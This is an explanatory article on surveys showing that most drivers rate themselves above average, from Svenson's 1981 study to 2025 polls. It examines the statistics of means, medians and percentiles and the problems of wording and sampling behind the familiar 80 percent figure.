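# Drivers who rate themselves above average: the surveys, the objections and the arithmetic

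## What do "average" and "above average" mean?

Most drivers think they drive better than the average driver. Surveys since the 1980s have usually put the share at about 80 percent, with a range of roughly 70 to 90. Svenson (1981) reported such a majority for both skill and safety in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* McCormick, Walkey and Green (1986) confirmed it with 178 drivers in *Comparative perceptions of driver ability*. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) replicated Svenson's result in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*.

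A driver can be better than average without being better than most drivers, depending on which average is meant. The usual objection to the drivers' ratings is that they cannot all be right, because only half of drivers can be above average. *Who Do You Consider Above Average?*, a popular account of the research from Everyday Psych, argues that most people think they are better than most people, which is "a mathematical impossibility", and so 90 percent of drivers cannot all be better than average. Most people cannot be better than most people, but it does not follow that 90 percent of drivers cannot be better than average.

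### Mean, median and percentile

The mean is the total of all scores divided by the number of people. The median is the middle score when the scores are in order from worst to best, and at most half of the people can score above it.

Suppose ten drivers take a driving test. Nine score 50 and one scores 0. The total is 450, so the mean is 45, and nine of the ten drivers are above it. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores when all ten are ranked. Both are 50, so the median is 50, and nobody is above it. So 90 percent of these drivers are above average if "average" means the mean, but none are if it means the median.

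A small difference in scores is enough to put most drivers above the mean. If the worst driver had scored 49 instead of 0, the mean would be 49.9 and the other nine drivers would still be above it, by a tenth of a point. A driver's claim to be above the mean can therefore be true but trivial.

A distribution (the spread of scores in a group) is skewed if it has a longer tail on one side, which pulls the mean away from the median. The direction of the skew affects whether most of the group is above or below the mean. If the driver who scored 0 is replaced with one who scores 100, the mean rises to 55, and nine of the ten drivers are now below it. In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, the mean and the median are the same, so half of the group is below average by either measure. The retort about drivers relies on the assumption that the distribution has roughly this shape.

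Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, note that a majority can be above or below average in a skewed distribution, though a majority cannot be above the median. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, also mention that most people can be above average, but say this occurs only in rare circumstances. It is not rare for road accidents. According to *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* (2013), accident counts are typically skewed, since most drivers report no accident in the one to three years that the data usually cover. The drivers who do report accidents raise the mean above zero, so most drivers have fewer accidents than the mean and are safer than average by this measure.

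Percentiles divide a ranking into hundredths, and deciles divide it into tenths. A driver at the 70th percentile is better than 70 percent of the group, and the top decile is the best 10 percent. Skew doesn't affect a ranking, because the worst driver is last whether he trails the next one by one point or by fifty. Ties can still cause confusion. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2009) places a person in the top half only if no more than half of the group, including himself, is at least as good as he is. By this rule, none of the nine drivers who scored 50 is in the top half, because nine tenths of the group did at least as well as each of them.

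How researchers put the question decides which of these ideas is in play. Zell and colleagues distinguish four methods:

- People rate themselves against the average person on a single scale, with "about the same" in the middle.
- People rate themselves and the average person on two separate scales, and the researcher takes the difference.
- People simply say whether they are above or below average.
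- People estimate what percentage of others they equal or surpass.

Only an answer in percentages clearly refers to a ranking. With the other methods, each respondent has to decide what "average" means, and few are likely to have a statistical definition in mind.

Many drivers may use "average" more loosely. In everyday speech it often means ordinary or even mediocre, as when someone calls a restaurant's food average. A driver who rates himself above average in this sense is claiming that he drives properly, which could be true of nearly everyone on the road. *When good = better than average* (Moore, 2007) proposes that people confuse relative judgments with absolute ones, so that someone who thinks "I am good at this" reports being better than others. Moore offers this to explain why people place themselves above average on simple tasks and below average on difficult ones.

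### Skill and safety

"Better", like "average", is ambiguous, because it can refer to skill or to safety. Driving skill is how well a person can control a car and read the road. Driving safety is how rarely a person's driving leads to crashes, which depends on caution as well as skill. *Driver Behavior* (1991), a chapter of the book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, distinguishes what a driver can do from what the driver does, and treats this as one of the central distinctions in traffic safety. It matters because ordinary driving is "self-paced", meaning that drivers choose their own speed and when to overtake. Someone who becomes more skillful can therefore use the gain to drive faster instead of having fewer crashes.

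In a 1974 study that the chapter describes, Williams and O'Neill got the names of people with national competition licenses from the Sports Car Club of America and compared their records on ordinary roads in Florida, New York and Texas with those of other drivers matched for sex and age. The racing drivers did worse in all 12 comparisons, with more crashes per year and more traffic violations, especially for speeding. They also drove more, but the extra distance did not explain the whole difference. The records don't show whether skill made the racers bolder or bold people take up racing. In either case, a racing driver could correctly place himself in the top decile for skill and still be a worse risk than a less skilled driver.

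Skill does seem to help drivers avoid crashes when somebody else sets their pace. One researcher used records from 1947 to 1973 to follow Helsinki bus and streetcar drivers, and found that their crash rates were closely correlated with their results on performance tests. Calgary bus drivers who processed information better in laboratory tests also had fewer crashes. A similar study of British bus drivers found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be statistically significant. All these drivers work to a schedule, so they have less freedom to use their skill to drive faster.

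Some questionnaires measure skill and safety separately. *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers* used the Driver Skill Inventory, which has 11 items on perceptual-motor skills, such as fluent driving, and 9 on safety skills, such as keeping to the speed limit. Drivers rate themselves on each item from very weak to very strong. They do not compare themselves with an average driver, so a high score is not a claim to be above average.

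The distinction between safety and skill also matters for the arithmetic. Accidents are one measure of safety, and their distribution is skewed, but skill may not be skewed in the same way. Even if most drivers are safer than the mean driver, it doesn't follow that most are also more skillful.

### Saying it, being it and having reason to believe it

Discussions of the 80 percent figure tend to run three claims together:

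- 80 percent of drivers say that they are above average.
- 80 percent of drivers are above average.
- 80 percent of drivers have good reason to think that they are above average.

Within the limits of its sample and wording, a survey can establish what drivers say about their driving, but not how well they drive. Finding that out requires accident records or driving tests, and a decision about which average to use. If "average" means the median, 80 percent of drivers cannot be above it, and no driving data are needed to show this. If it means the mean, 80 percent could be above it, depending on how the scores are distributed.

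A match between the percentage of drivers who say they are above the mean and the percentage who are would not show that drivers rate themselves accurately. If eight drivers in ten say they are above the mean and eight in ten are, only six may be in both groups. Two drivers would then be overrating themselves and two underrating themselves.

Whether drivers have good reason for their belief depends on what they know. Suppose an examiner ranks ten drivers, with no ties, and means to send a letter of congratulation to the best five. By mistake, two more letters go to drivers picked at random from the other five. All ten drivers learn that two extra letters went out, but not who got them. Each of the seven drivers with a letter should put the chance that he is in the better half at five in seven, or about 71 percent. If all ten were asked, those seven would say that they are probably in the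 better half. Five of them would be right, and the other two would be wrong even though they had reasoned just as well.

Benoît and colleagues make the general point with a formal model. When most people in a survey place themselves above the median, some of them appear to rank themselves too high, but the result alone does not show that anyone has made an error of judgment. Zell and colleagues, by contrast, regard percentile answers as the least ambiguous sign of bias because only half of a group can be above the median. That limit proves that some of the seven letter-holders are mistaken, but to show that any of them is biased, one has to know what evidence they had.

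Drivers can also be right that they are above average without having a good reason to think so. The nine who scored 50 on the test are above the mean, but if nobody has told them the results and they believe it only because they like to think well of themselves, they are right by luck.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Moore and Healy distinguished three meanings of "overconfidence." One of these, overestimation, is thinking that one's own performance is better than it is. Their example is a student who believes he answered five out of ten questions correctly when he got three. A driver who thinks he can stop within 30 meters but needs 40 overestimates himself, even if everyone else needs 50.

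Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range that they are 90 percent certain contains it. The ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. A driver is overprecise if he is certain that he belongs at the 80th percentile when his evidence would fit anything from the 40th to the 95th, even if the 80th is correct.

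By Moore and Healy's count, about 64 percent of the empirical studies of overconfidence dealt with overestimation, 31 percent with overprecision and only 5 percent with overplacement, although a search for "better-than-average" turned up another 146 articles. The surveys of drivers measure overplacement. They can't be used to infer the other errors, because the errors often go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy count driving among the easier domains, so a driver may well underestimate his own driving and still rank himself too high, if he underestimates everyone else's even more.

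The two groups of researchers define "overplacement" differently. Moore and Healy compare a person's belief with the actual difference in scores, so the two drivers who received letters by mistake would count as overplacing themselves. Benoît and colleagues use the word only for people who rank themselves higher than their evidence supports, which neither driver does. The narrower definition is more helpful when discussing drivers because it separates bad luck from bad judgment.

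### The two names of the effect

The term "illusory superiority" comes from Dutch-language psychology. Van Yperen and Buunk used it in 1991. Hoorens and Buunk (1992), in *Zelfdienende Vertekeningen in Sociale Vergelijking* ("Self-Serving Biases in Social Comparison"), studied it in high school students together with unrealistic optimism, the expectation of a better future for oneself than for others. They defined illusory superiority as "the belief to be better than others". The name implies that the belief is false, but the definition doesn't require it to be. Taken literally, the definition includes a rally champion who correctly believes that he handles a car better than other people do.

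"Better-than-average effect" is the more neutral label. Zell and colleagues define it as the tendency to rate one's own abilities, attributes or personality traits more favorably than those of the average peer. A rating can fit this definition and still be accurate, although they go on to treat the effect as a form of bias. A critic who thinks that many drivers have good grounds for their answers can still use the term.

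## What did the surveys of the 1980s ask, and what did drivers answer?

Studies had found that most drivers think well of their own driving before Svenson's survey made the idea famous. Two Finnish researchers, Näätänen and Summala, had summarized studies in which 70 to 80 percent of drivers put themselves in the safer half, and Svenson wanted to check that result. According to Koppel and colleagues, a 1965 study by Preston and Harris also inspired him.

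A version of Svenson's finding was in circulation before his 1981 article. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, cite a 1977 work by Svenson for the claim that 75 to 90 percent of drivers in various countries consider themselves better than average. They explained motorists' reluctance to wear seat belts mainly by the fact that a serious accident on any one trip is too unlikely to worry about, and they thought that drivers' high opinion of themselves made belts seem even less useful.

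### Svenson's ten boxes

Svenson questioned 81 students in Oregon and 80 in Stockholm. Each student rated their own driving for either safety or skill, which made four groups. They compared themselves with the other people in the experiment, not with drivers in general. Svenson reminded them that drivers are not all equally safe (or skilled), and that somebody had to come first and somebody last. He acknowledged that the question was difficult because they did not know everyone there or how well they all drove, and asked for the most accurate estimate they could make.

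Koppel and colleagues later reused this wording for drivers across the United States. They asked people to compare their "skill" with other people's even in the question about safety, so some may have been thinking about skill when they rated their safety.

The students chose one of ten boxes, from 0–10 percent for the least safe or skilled drivers to 91–100 percent for the most. The median falls between the fifth box (41–50) and the sixth (51–60), so anyone who chose the sixth box or higher was claiming to be better than the median driver in the group.

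| Group | Rated | Students | Above the median, by their own estimate | Box containing the median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety | 40 | 35 (88%) | 81–90 |
| United States | Skill | 41 | 38 (93%) | 71–80 |
| Sweden | Safety | 35 | 27 (77%) | 71–80 |
| Sweden | Skill | 45 | 31 (69%) | 61–70 |

Of the 161 students, 131 (81 percent) put themselves above the median. That is close to the usually quoted 80 percent, but it averages quite different results: 90 percent of the Americans and about 73 percent of the Swedes. Overall, the difference between safety (83 percent) and skill (80 percent) was smaller, because the Americans were more likely to claim above-median skill than safety, while the Swedes did the reverse.

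Fewer Americans claimed to be safer than the median than claimed to be more skillful, but those who rated their safety placed themselves further above it. Half of them thought they were among the safest 20 percent. Benoît and colleagues, who test whether such answers could be rational, cite the 82.5 percent of Americans who put themselves in the top 30 percent. They describe this as a rating of skill, but in Svenson's table it is a rating of safety. The arithmetic confirms this, because 33 of the 40 people who rated their safety make 82.5 percent, and no number out of the 41 who rated their skill does. So of the 35 Americans who thought they were safer than the median, only two placed themselves between the 51st and the 70th percentile.

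Svenson's article gives inconsistent median answers for skill. In his table, the median is in the 71–80 box for the Americans and the 61–70 box for the Swedes, but his text puts both one box lower, and Koppel and colleagues repeat the figures from the text. Half of the Americans ranked themselves among the most skilled 30 percent according to the table, or 40 percent according to the text. The table is more reliable because readers can calculate the medians from the answers in it. The shares of drivers who ranked themselves above the median driver are the same either way.

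Koppel and colleagues also found flaws in the boxes. The lowest one covers eleven percentages and the others ten, which hardly matters. More seriously, there is no box for the exact middle, so a student who considered himself average had to choose between 41–50 and 51–60. If he chose 51–60, he was counted as thinking he was better than most.

But this can't explain Svenson's result. Even if everyone who chose the 51–60 box meant only "average", at least half of each group chose a higher box, going by the medians in the table. Among the Swedes who rated their skill, the most modest of the four groups, at least 23 of 45 put themselves above the 60th percentile, though only 40 percent of any group can rank that high.

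At most 20 of the 40 Americans who rated their safety could be safer than the median of their group. Since 35 said they were, at least 15 were wrong. The same subtraction gives at least 18 mistaken Americans for skill, and at least 10 mistaken Swedes for safety and 9 for skill. In total, at least 52 students were wrong, about a third of the whole sample. This calculation assumes that the students compared themselves with their own group and agreed on what makes a driver safe or skilled. It doesn't show which students were wrong, or whether they had been unreasonable.

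Moore, in *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, points out that most scholars understate what Svenson's study shows. They cite it as evidence that most people think they are better drivers than average, which could be true of most people if the average is the mean. But Svenson asked drivers for their position in a ranking, and more than half of drivers cannot be in the top half. The looser wording began with Svenson's own abstract, which reports that most participants considered themselves more skillful and less risky than "the average driver".

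Svenson ran no statistical tests and did not reward accurate answers. Benoît and colleagues object that people who have nothing to gain from accuracy may prefer to look competent, or modest. Moore doubts that the students were showing off, since there is little point in boasting to a researcher on a questionnaire. He adds that when other researchers paid people for accuracy, the payments did not come close to eliminating the tendency to rank themselves too high.

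### Ratings without a ranking

In *Comparative perceptions of driver ability*, McCormick, Walkey and Green asked 178 drivers to rate "me as a driver," "an average driver" and "a very good driver" on eight scales, rather than to rank themselves. Later reviewers place these drivers in New Zealand. Each scale ran between two opposite adjectives, a format psychologists call a semantic differential. The pairs were foolish–wise, unpredictable–predictable, unreliable–reliable, inconsiderate–considerate, dangerous–safe, tense–relaxed, worthless–valuable and irresponsible–responsible. Drivers counted as rating themselves above average on a scale if they gave themselves a better score than they gave the average driver.

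Suppose a driver rates the average driver 4 out of 7 for safety and himself 5. He thinks he is somewhat safer than the typical driver he has in mind, which doesn't mean he thinks he is safer than half of all drivers. All 178 New Zealanders could have answered this way without contradiction, because they were comparing themselves with an imaginary driver who took no part in the study. Svenson's students, by contrast, were ranking themselves among the people around them, so only half of them could be in the top half.

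The choice of adjectives limits what the study can show. Only one of the eight pairs, dangerous–safe, is plainly about safety, and none is about handling a car. Several describe manners or temperament, and a driver who rates himself as more considerate and more responsible than average is not making a claim about his skill.

The drivers also rated themselves below "a very good driver", so they apparently saw themselves as good but not outstanding. Whether they were more modest than the Americans in Svenson's study, half of whom put themselves among the safest 20 percent, depends on how common they thought very good drivers were. Someone who believes that one driver in ten is very good can rank himself just below that tenth and still claim a place in the top 20 percent.

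McCormick and colleagues report in their abstract that a substantial majority of drivers, "up to 80%", rated themselves above average on a number of important characteristics. "Up to" makes 80 percent the maximum, so the share must have been lower on some scales. Later writers often say that almost 80 percent of the drivers rated themselves above average overall, a stronger claim that the abstract does not support. The familiar 80 percent therefore comes from more than one survey. It is the top of the range that Näätänen and Summala gave for the older studies, the highest share that McCormick and colleagues found on any scale, and roughly the middle of Svenson's four results.

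Sivak, Soler and Trankle (1989), in *Cross-cultural differences in driver self-assessment*, borrowed six of the eight scales and gave them to 60 drivers each in the United States, Spain and West Germany. The drivers first described themselves without comparison, for instance as very safe or somewhat dangerous, and then compared themselves with the average driver in their own country. Each rating had five possible answers, and the middle answer for the comparison was "about average".

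The table shows the percentage in each country who chose one of the two favorable answers.

| Compared with the average driver | United States | Spain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 92 | 68 | 57 |
| More responsible | 82 | 68 | 73 |
| More considerate | 82 | 67 | 77 |
| Wiser | 70 | 67 | 67 |
| More predictable | 70 | 60 | 58 |
| More relaxed | 47 | 48 | 58 |

Sivak and colleagues report that a majority in each country viewed themselves positively on every scale. This is slightly too strong, since fewer than half of the Americans and Spaniards thought they were more relaxed than average. Most of the other figures lie between 57 and 77 percent, and only three, all American, reach 80. The "about average" option may be one reason these figures are lower than Svenson's, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that it's hard to be sure.

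Because drivers could call themselves average, the relevant comparison is between those who put themselves above average and those who put themselves below, not between the share above average and fifty percent. Of the 180 drivers, 130 said they were safer than average and 5, all West German, said they were more dangerous. Among the West Germans, 57 percent said they were safer than average, nearly seven for every one who said they were more dangerous.

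In the last two questions, which did not use the word "average", drivers rated their own skills from "very bad driver" to "very good driver", and then rated the majority of drivers in their country in the same way. Among the Americans, 90 percent said they were good or very good drivers, but only 30 percent said this of the majority. The corresponding figures were 68 and 37 percent in West Germany, and 50 and 20 percent in Spain. No respondent in any of the three countries rated the majority as very good.

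American and West German drivers' answers about themselves are hard to reconcile with their answers about drivers in general. If the drivers were right about themselves and were typical of their country, then most drivers there were good, and the people who denied it were wrong. This conclusion requires no assumption about means, medians or the shape of a distribution, but it does require that people applied the same standard to themselves as to everyone else.

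### New drivers and students

The largest of these surveys covered people who had recently learned to drive. In *Drivers' assessment of their own driving ability*, Spolander (1983) analyzed about 1,300 replies to a postal questionnaire in which Swedish drivers compared themselves with drivers in general. Some had just received their licenses and others had held them for a year or more. Their answers fell into two clusters, one for technical skill and one for defensive driving.

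In an article in Swedish, Spolander (1983) reported how drivers rated their technical and defensive skills against those of the average Swedish driver. The technical items included driving on slippery roads, getting out of a skid, reacting quickly and driving fast when necessary. On most of these, men who had just received their licenses rated themselves about average, and men with more experience rated themselves higher. Women rated themselves below average on several technical items even after three years. Both sexes rated themselves about average on defensive driving, such as driving cautiously, planning ahead and staying out of critical situations.

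The new drivers as a group did not rate themselves better than average, and the women rated themselves lower. These results don't fit the usual account that nearly everyone claims to be better than average. However, Spolander plotted each group's average rating, not the share of people who rated themselves above average, so his results can't be compared directly with Svenson's 69 to 93 percent.

Spolander nevertheless concluded that men overestimated their skill, especially when they had only just qualified. The average driver has years of practice, so a beginner who thinks he is as good as average is probably wrong. In Sweden at the time, drivers aged 18 and 19 had eight to ten times the injury risk of middle-aged drivers. Young drivers, particularly men, also believed they reacted quickly. In simple laboratory tests they did, but when researchers showed drivers films of dangerous traffic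 situations, the youngest were as slow to react as the oldest. Spolander took these facts from other research, and his own questionnaire could not show that any particular respondent was wrong. But it does suggest that people can overrate themselves without saying they are above average.

He also asked how fast people drove and how often they overtook. Drivers who rated their technical skill highly said they drove faster than others, both in town and on highways, and overtook more often. This was true of men and women, whatever their experience. Ratings of defensive ability were not linked to speed or overtaking in this way. Asking people only whether they are "better drivers" therefore doesn't separate confidence in technical skill from confidence in defensive ability.

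DeJoy (1987), in *The optimism bias and traffic safety*, asked American college students with an average age of 21 to compare themselves with other drivers. The students thought they were safer, more skillful and less likely to have an accident. In a follow-up, *The optimism bias and traffic accident risk perception* (DeJoy, 1989), college-age drivers compared themselves with their peers and again showed significant optimism.

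The change of comparison group matters because young drivers as a group have more accidents than older ones. If typical 21-year-olds believe they are safer than drivers in general, most of them are wrong. When they compare themselves with people their own age, the high accident rate of young drivers applies to both sides, so it isn't evidence against any one driver's belief.

DeJoy's students became more optimistic as they gained driving experience, much as Spolander's men did. People do get better at driving with practice, so this is not in itself a sign of growing delusion. In the 1989 study, the students were also more optimistic about accidents they considered controllable. DeJoy concluded that people persistently overestimate their control over events. The pattern fits his explanation, but it would also appear if the students judged their own control correctly and were wrong only in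 thinking that their peers would make less use of theirs.

Groeger and Brown (1989), in *Assessing one's own and others' driving ability*, suggest that the widely reported tendency of drivers to overestimate their ability "may be largely artifactual", meaning that the method of asking may produce most of it. In their studies, men and women described their own driving in similar terms, which conflicts with Spolander's results for technical skill. Differences between age groups disappeared once Groeger and Brown accounted for driving experience. Young men did describe their driving as more reckless and less smooth than other drivers did, so at least some drivers were willing to report their own faults.

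In the study by Sivak and colleagues, younger drivers rated themselves less favorably on most scales, and most of these differences also vanished when the researchers allowed for driving experience. But older drivers had nearly always been driving for longer (the correlation between age group and years of driving was 0.83), so the researchers could not really separate age from experience.

Svenson studied the subject again in 1985, with Fischhoff and MacGregor. Koppel and colleagues regard that study and Groeger and Brown's as repeating the essentials of the 1981 survey, but with fairly small samples and different response scales. The 1985 study is also an early source for the argument that the drivers must be wrong because most people cannot be safer than average. Most people cannot be safer than the median driver, but they can be safer than the mean. Svenson's 1981 finding did not depend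 on this distinction, because the students had answered in percentiles.

### Whom the samples represent

Bonnefon says in *Who's afraid of driverless cars?* that studies of this kind generally use fewer than 200 people, though he thinks together they show the phenomenon is real. Svenson had 161 participants, McCormick and colleagues had 178, and Sivak and colleagues had 180. Spolander's survey was much larger but covered only people in their first few years of driving.

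Splitting a small sample makes the percentages less certain. Svenson's figure of 69 percent for the Swedes' ratings of their own skill comes from 45 people. Even if they had been a random sample of Swedish drivers, the margin of error would put the true figure between about 54 and 80 percent. They were students in Stockholm, so the uncertainty about Swedish drivers is greater. The two national groups also differed in age, with a median of 22 for the Americans and 33 for the Swedes, so one can't read the gap between their answers as a measure of national character.

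Svenson's students were unrepresentative, but he asked them to compare themselves with each other, so no more than half of them could be in the top half of the comparison group. The other surveys lack this advantage. Sivak and colleagues recruited their Americans mainly in Ann Arbor, a university city in Michigan, and asked them about the average American driver. If careful people were more likely to live there, or to volunteer, 92 percent of the sample could have been safer than the median American driver. That seems unlikely, but the questionnaire can't rule it out.

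In each country, Sivak and colleagues recruited ten men and ten women from each of three age groups (19 to 21, 35 to 45, and 65 to 75). This is a sensible way to compare age groups, but it leaves out everyone in between and gives the oldest group as much weight as the middle-aged. Most of the Spanish participants came from Valencia and most of the Germans from Münster. The researchers paid the Americans and some of the Germans, but none of the Spaniards. Sivak and colleagues warn that the apparent differences between countries could be due to how they found their participants.

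Similar results from many countries are more reassuring than a large sample in any one study. Sandroni and Squintani (2004), in *A Survey on Overconfidence, Insurance and Self-Assessment Training Programs*, list studies from eleven countries, including Australia, Canada, Finland and France, in which drivers thought they were less likely than the average driver to have an accident. So many researchers are unlikely to have recruited unusually good drivers by chance. Sandroni and Squintani also say that people underestimate such risks relative to others in samples of any age or sex. That is hard to reconcile with the newly licensed Swedes, who rated their defensive driving as no better than average.

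Together, the surveys make it very likely that in many places most drivers would rate themselves favorably. They do not establish that the share is 80 percent in any country. To estimate that share, a researcher would have to draw a random sample of a country's drivers and ask them where they rank among all its drivers, and none of these researchers did both.

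## Have later surveys found the same?

Later surveys have also found that most drivers rate themselves above average, but the share ranges from 54 to 93 percent. The closest repetition of Svenson's study also asked drivers to rank themselves, but they were not randomly selected. The best recent poll used a random sample of American drivers, though it did not ask them for a ranking.

### Svenson's question, asked again

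In 2019, Koppel and colleagues put Svenson's questions to 1,203 American drivers aged 18 to 87, slightly more than half of them women. The drivers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers preregistered the study, putting their analysis plan on record before collecting any answers, which kept them from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one.

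Unlike Svenson's students, the online workers rated both their safety and their skill, in random order, and compared themselves with people in their own state rather than with each other. This comparison is easier to make, because people see other drivers from their state every day, while the students had to guess how strangers drove. The comparison group is also more clearly defined. As the traffic safety site Science Serving Society points out, surveys usually don't make clear whether "average" refers to drivers in one's city, country or the world.

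The disadvantage is that the answers no longer prove anyone wrong, because workers on a task website could all be better drivers than most people in their states. That is very unlikely, because nothing about the work seems likely to attract good drivers. If the workers were typical of their states, at least 43 percent of those who used Svenson's boxes overrated their safety.

Koppel and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on the choice of answers. They assigned each person one of three scales at random, separately for each question:

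- Svenson's ten boxes.
- A similar scale with an extra option in the middle, "50% (average)".
- A seven-point scale from "far below average" to "far above average", with "average" in the middle.

The table gives the percentage of drivers who placed themselves above, at and below the middle of each scale.

| Scale | Rated | Drivers | Above | Average | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svenson's boxes | Safety | 413 | 93 | not offered | 7 |
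| Svenson's boxes | Skill | 405 | 91 | not offered | 9 |
| With "50% (average)" | Safety | 403 | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| With "50% (average)" | Skill | 419 | 78 | 15 | 7 |
| Seven points | Safety | 387 | 81 | 16 | 3 |
| Seven points | Skill | 379 | 75 | 21 | 4 |

One of these figures corrects an apparent misprint. The published percentages for safety on the seven-point scale add up to 102.3, with 2.6 percent of drivers at the second-lowest point. If that 2.6 should be 0.3, the percentages add up to 100 and the average rating matches the one Koppel and colleagues report. Either way, 81 percent of drivers rated themselves above average.

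Given Svenson's response options, the 2019 American sample answered much as his American students had. Of those students, 88 percent claimed above-median safety and 93 percent above-median skill. An "average" option made little difference to safety ratings, but it cut the share claiming above-median skill by 13 percentage points. So some drivers counted as "above average" with Svenson's options may mean only that they are no worse than other drivers.

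The extra option may also have made people more modest in general. If it had drawn only drivers who thought they were average, the boxes on either side of it should have lost about as many people as it gained. For skill, 14.6 percent chose the new option, but those two boxes lost only about 7 percentage points between them, and the top two boxes lost another 8. Perhaps seeing the word "average" reminded people that many drivers are about as good as they are. Different people used each scale, though, so some of the shift could be chance. The drop in the top boxes was also smaller for safety, at about 4 points.

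The percentage above the middle is therefore a poor measure of how highly drivers think of themselves, because it depends heavily on people who are close to the middle. The median answer is more stable: it was in the 71–80 box for both safety and skill, with or without the "average" option, so about half of the drivers thought they were in the top 30 percent. Even for skill with the "average" option, where the claims were most modest, 68 percent put themselves above the 60th percentile, although only 40 percent of a state's drivers can be there.

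The seven-point scale gave the lowest shares of people rating themselves above average, but its results are harder to interpret because respondents compared themselves with "average" instead of giving a rank. Most of those who rated themselves above average chose one of the top two points, not the point just above the middle. Of all respondents, 56 percent chose one of the top two points for safety and 49 percent for skill, and the second-highest point was the most common answer.

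### Driving compared with other abilities

Zell and colleagues combined the results of 124 articles on the better-than-average effect, covering 291 samples and almost a million people. They measured how far the average self-rating was above the middle of the scale, or above the average rating of other people, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers are spread). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The effect was 0.78 overall, 0.89 for personality traits, and 0.51 for abilities, which include driving.

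On the seven-point scale, Koppel and colleagues found effects of 1.39 for safety and 1.19 for skill, more than twice the average effect for abilities. The type of scale may explain part of the gap. In the studies that Zell and colleagues collected, the effect was 0.91 when people compared themselves with others on a single scale, but 0.62 when they estimated their percentile. Koppel and colleagues, however, found an effect at least as large when drivers answered in percentiles.

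The ease of driving may matter more. In seven samples where people rated themselves on both easy and hard abilities, the effect was 1.10 for the easy ones and −0.52 for the hard ones, where people thought they were worse than average. Moore and Healy count driving among the easier tasks, and the results for drivers look much like those for other easy abilities.

An average of published studies can be too high if journals prefer striking results. Zell and colleagues found little sign of this overall, but their figure for abilities falls from 0.51 to 0.09 on their most pessimistic assumption about how strongly journals favor results in the expected direction. This is a good reason to give the preregistered study of drivers more weight than another small study with the same result. The meta-analysis leaves out predictions about the future, so it does not cover surveys in which drivers said they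 were less likely than others to have an accident.

### National polls

*Factors that drivers say motivate safe driving practices* (Williams, Paek and Lund, 1995) reported that drivers in a national survey tended to rate themselves above average for safety. The strongest recent evidence comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American motor clubs support. Its *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports a survey of 2,699 licensed drivers in July and August 2025. The polling company Ipsos drew them from a panel that it recruits at random by telephone and mail. Nobody can volunteer for the panel, and Ipsos provides internet access to households that lack it. For percentages near 80, the margin of error is about two points.

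Drivers in the survey answered the question "Compared to other drivers, how safe of a driver are you?" by choosing "much safer", "somewhat safer", "about the same" or one of two matching answers for less safe drivers. They rated their skill and other aspects of their driving in the same way. On safety, 31 percent said "much safer" and 47 percent "somewhat safer", a total of 78 percent. Another 21 percent said "about the same", and between 1 and 2 percent said they were less safe. On skill, 61 percent thought they were better than other drivers, 35 percent about the same and 4 percent worse.

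This is a good estimate of what American drivers say about themselves. But "other drivers" is no more exact than "the average driver". Someone who says he is safer than other drivers could be thinking of the ones he notices, such as those who tailgate him.

Drivers were more likely to rate themselves the same as others when the survey asked about speed. Half said they drove about as fast as others, 32 percent said slower and 19 percent said faster, whereas 66 percent said they were less aggressive than others and 10 percent said more. Speed is easier to observe than aggression, which may leave less room for a flattering answer, and many people see no particular merit in driving slowly.

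Drivers who called themselves more skillful than others were more likely to report repeatedly driving 15 miles per hour over the limit on a freeway, changing lanes rapidly or tailgating, and not wearing a seat belt. Similarly, Spolander found that Swedes who were confident of their technical skill said they drove faster. Zhang and Steinbach write that these drivers were also more likely to run red lights, but their table shows odds about 27 percent lower than for other drivers.

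Commercial polls give a wider range of results. The lowest comes from an online survey of 2,015 American consumers that the loan-comparison company LendingTree commissioned in November 2025. *Most Americans Think They’re Good Drivers, but Some Have Risky Habits* reports that 54 percent of drivers described their skills as above average, 41 percent as about average and 3 percent as below average. The sample was not random, but the pollsters used quotas to make it resemble the population.

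The highest recent figure comes from a poll by Arity, a company that analyzes driving data. Of 1,000 American drivers, 85 percent rated themselves safer than average, according to *Survey* (Collins, 2026), a summary for a Connecticut radio station. In the previous three months, 82 percent had done at least one potentially unsafe thing while driving, by their own admission, most often exceeding the limit by more than five miles per hour. The two answers are compatible, because a driver who sometimes speeds may still be safer than one who speeds every day. Collins does not give the wording of the question or say whether drivers could call themselves average.

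Wording matters even when two polls both mention the average driver. ConsumerAffairs' *What America's driving habits reveal about road safety* reports that 31 percent of drivers rated themselves "excellent" compared with the average driver, 41 percent "above average", 27 percent "average" and about 1 percent "below average" or "poor". Counting the first two groups as above average gives 72 percent, but "excellent" is a grade rather than a comparison, so someone could choose it without thinking about other drivers.

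Other polls don't ask drivers to compare themselves with anyone. IA Magazine's *Driver Overconfidence Is Making Distracted Driving Worse* describes a survey by the insurer Nationwide in which 80 percent of consumers rated their own driving very highly and only 15 percent called other drivers "very good" or "excellent". The first figure matches the familiar 80 percent, but it isn't the share of drivers who say they are better than average. The contrast between the two figures is more informative, and it resembles the answers of the American and German drivers in the 1980s who thought that they drove well and most of their compatriots did not.

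In all the polls that offered a middle answer, as in the survey by Sivak and colleagues, between 54 and 78 percent of people said they were better than average, and no more than about 4 percent said they were worse. In the LendingTree poll, which at first looks like an exception, 18 people rated themselves above average for every one who chose below.

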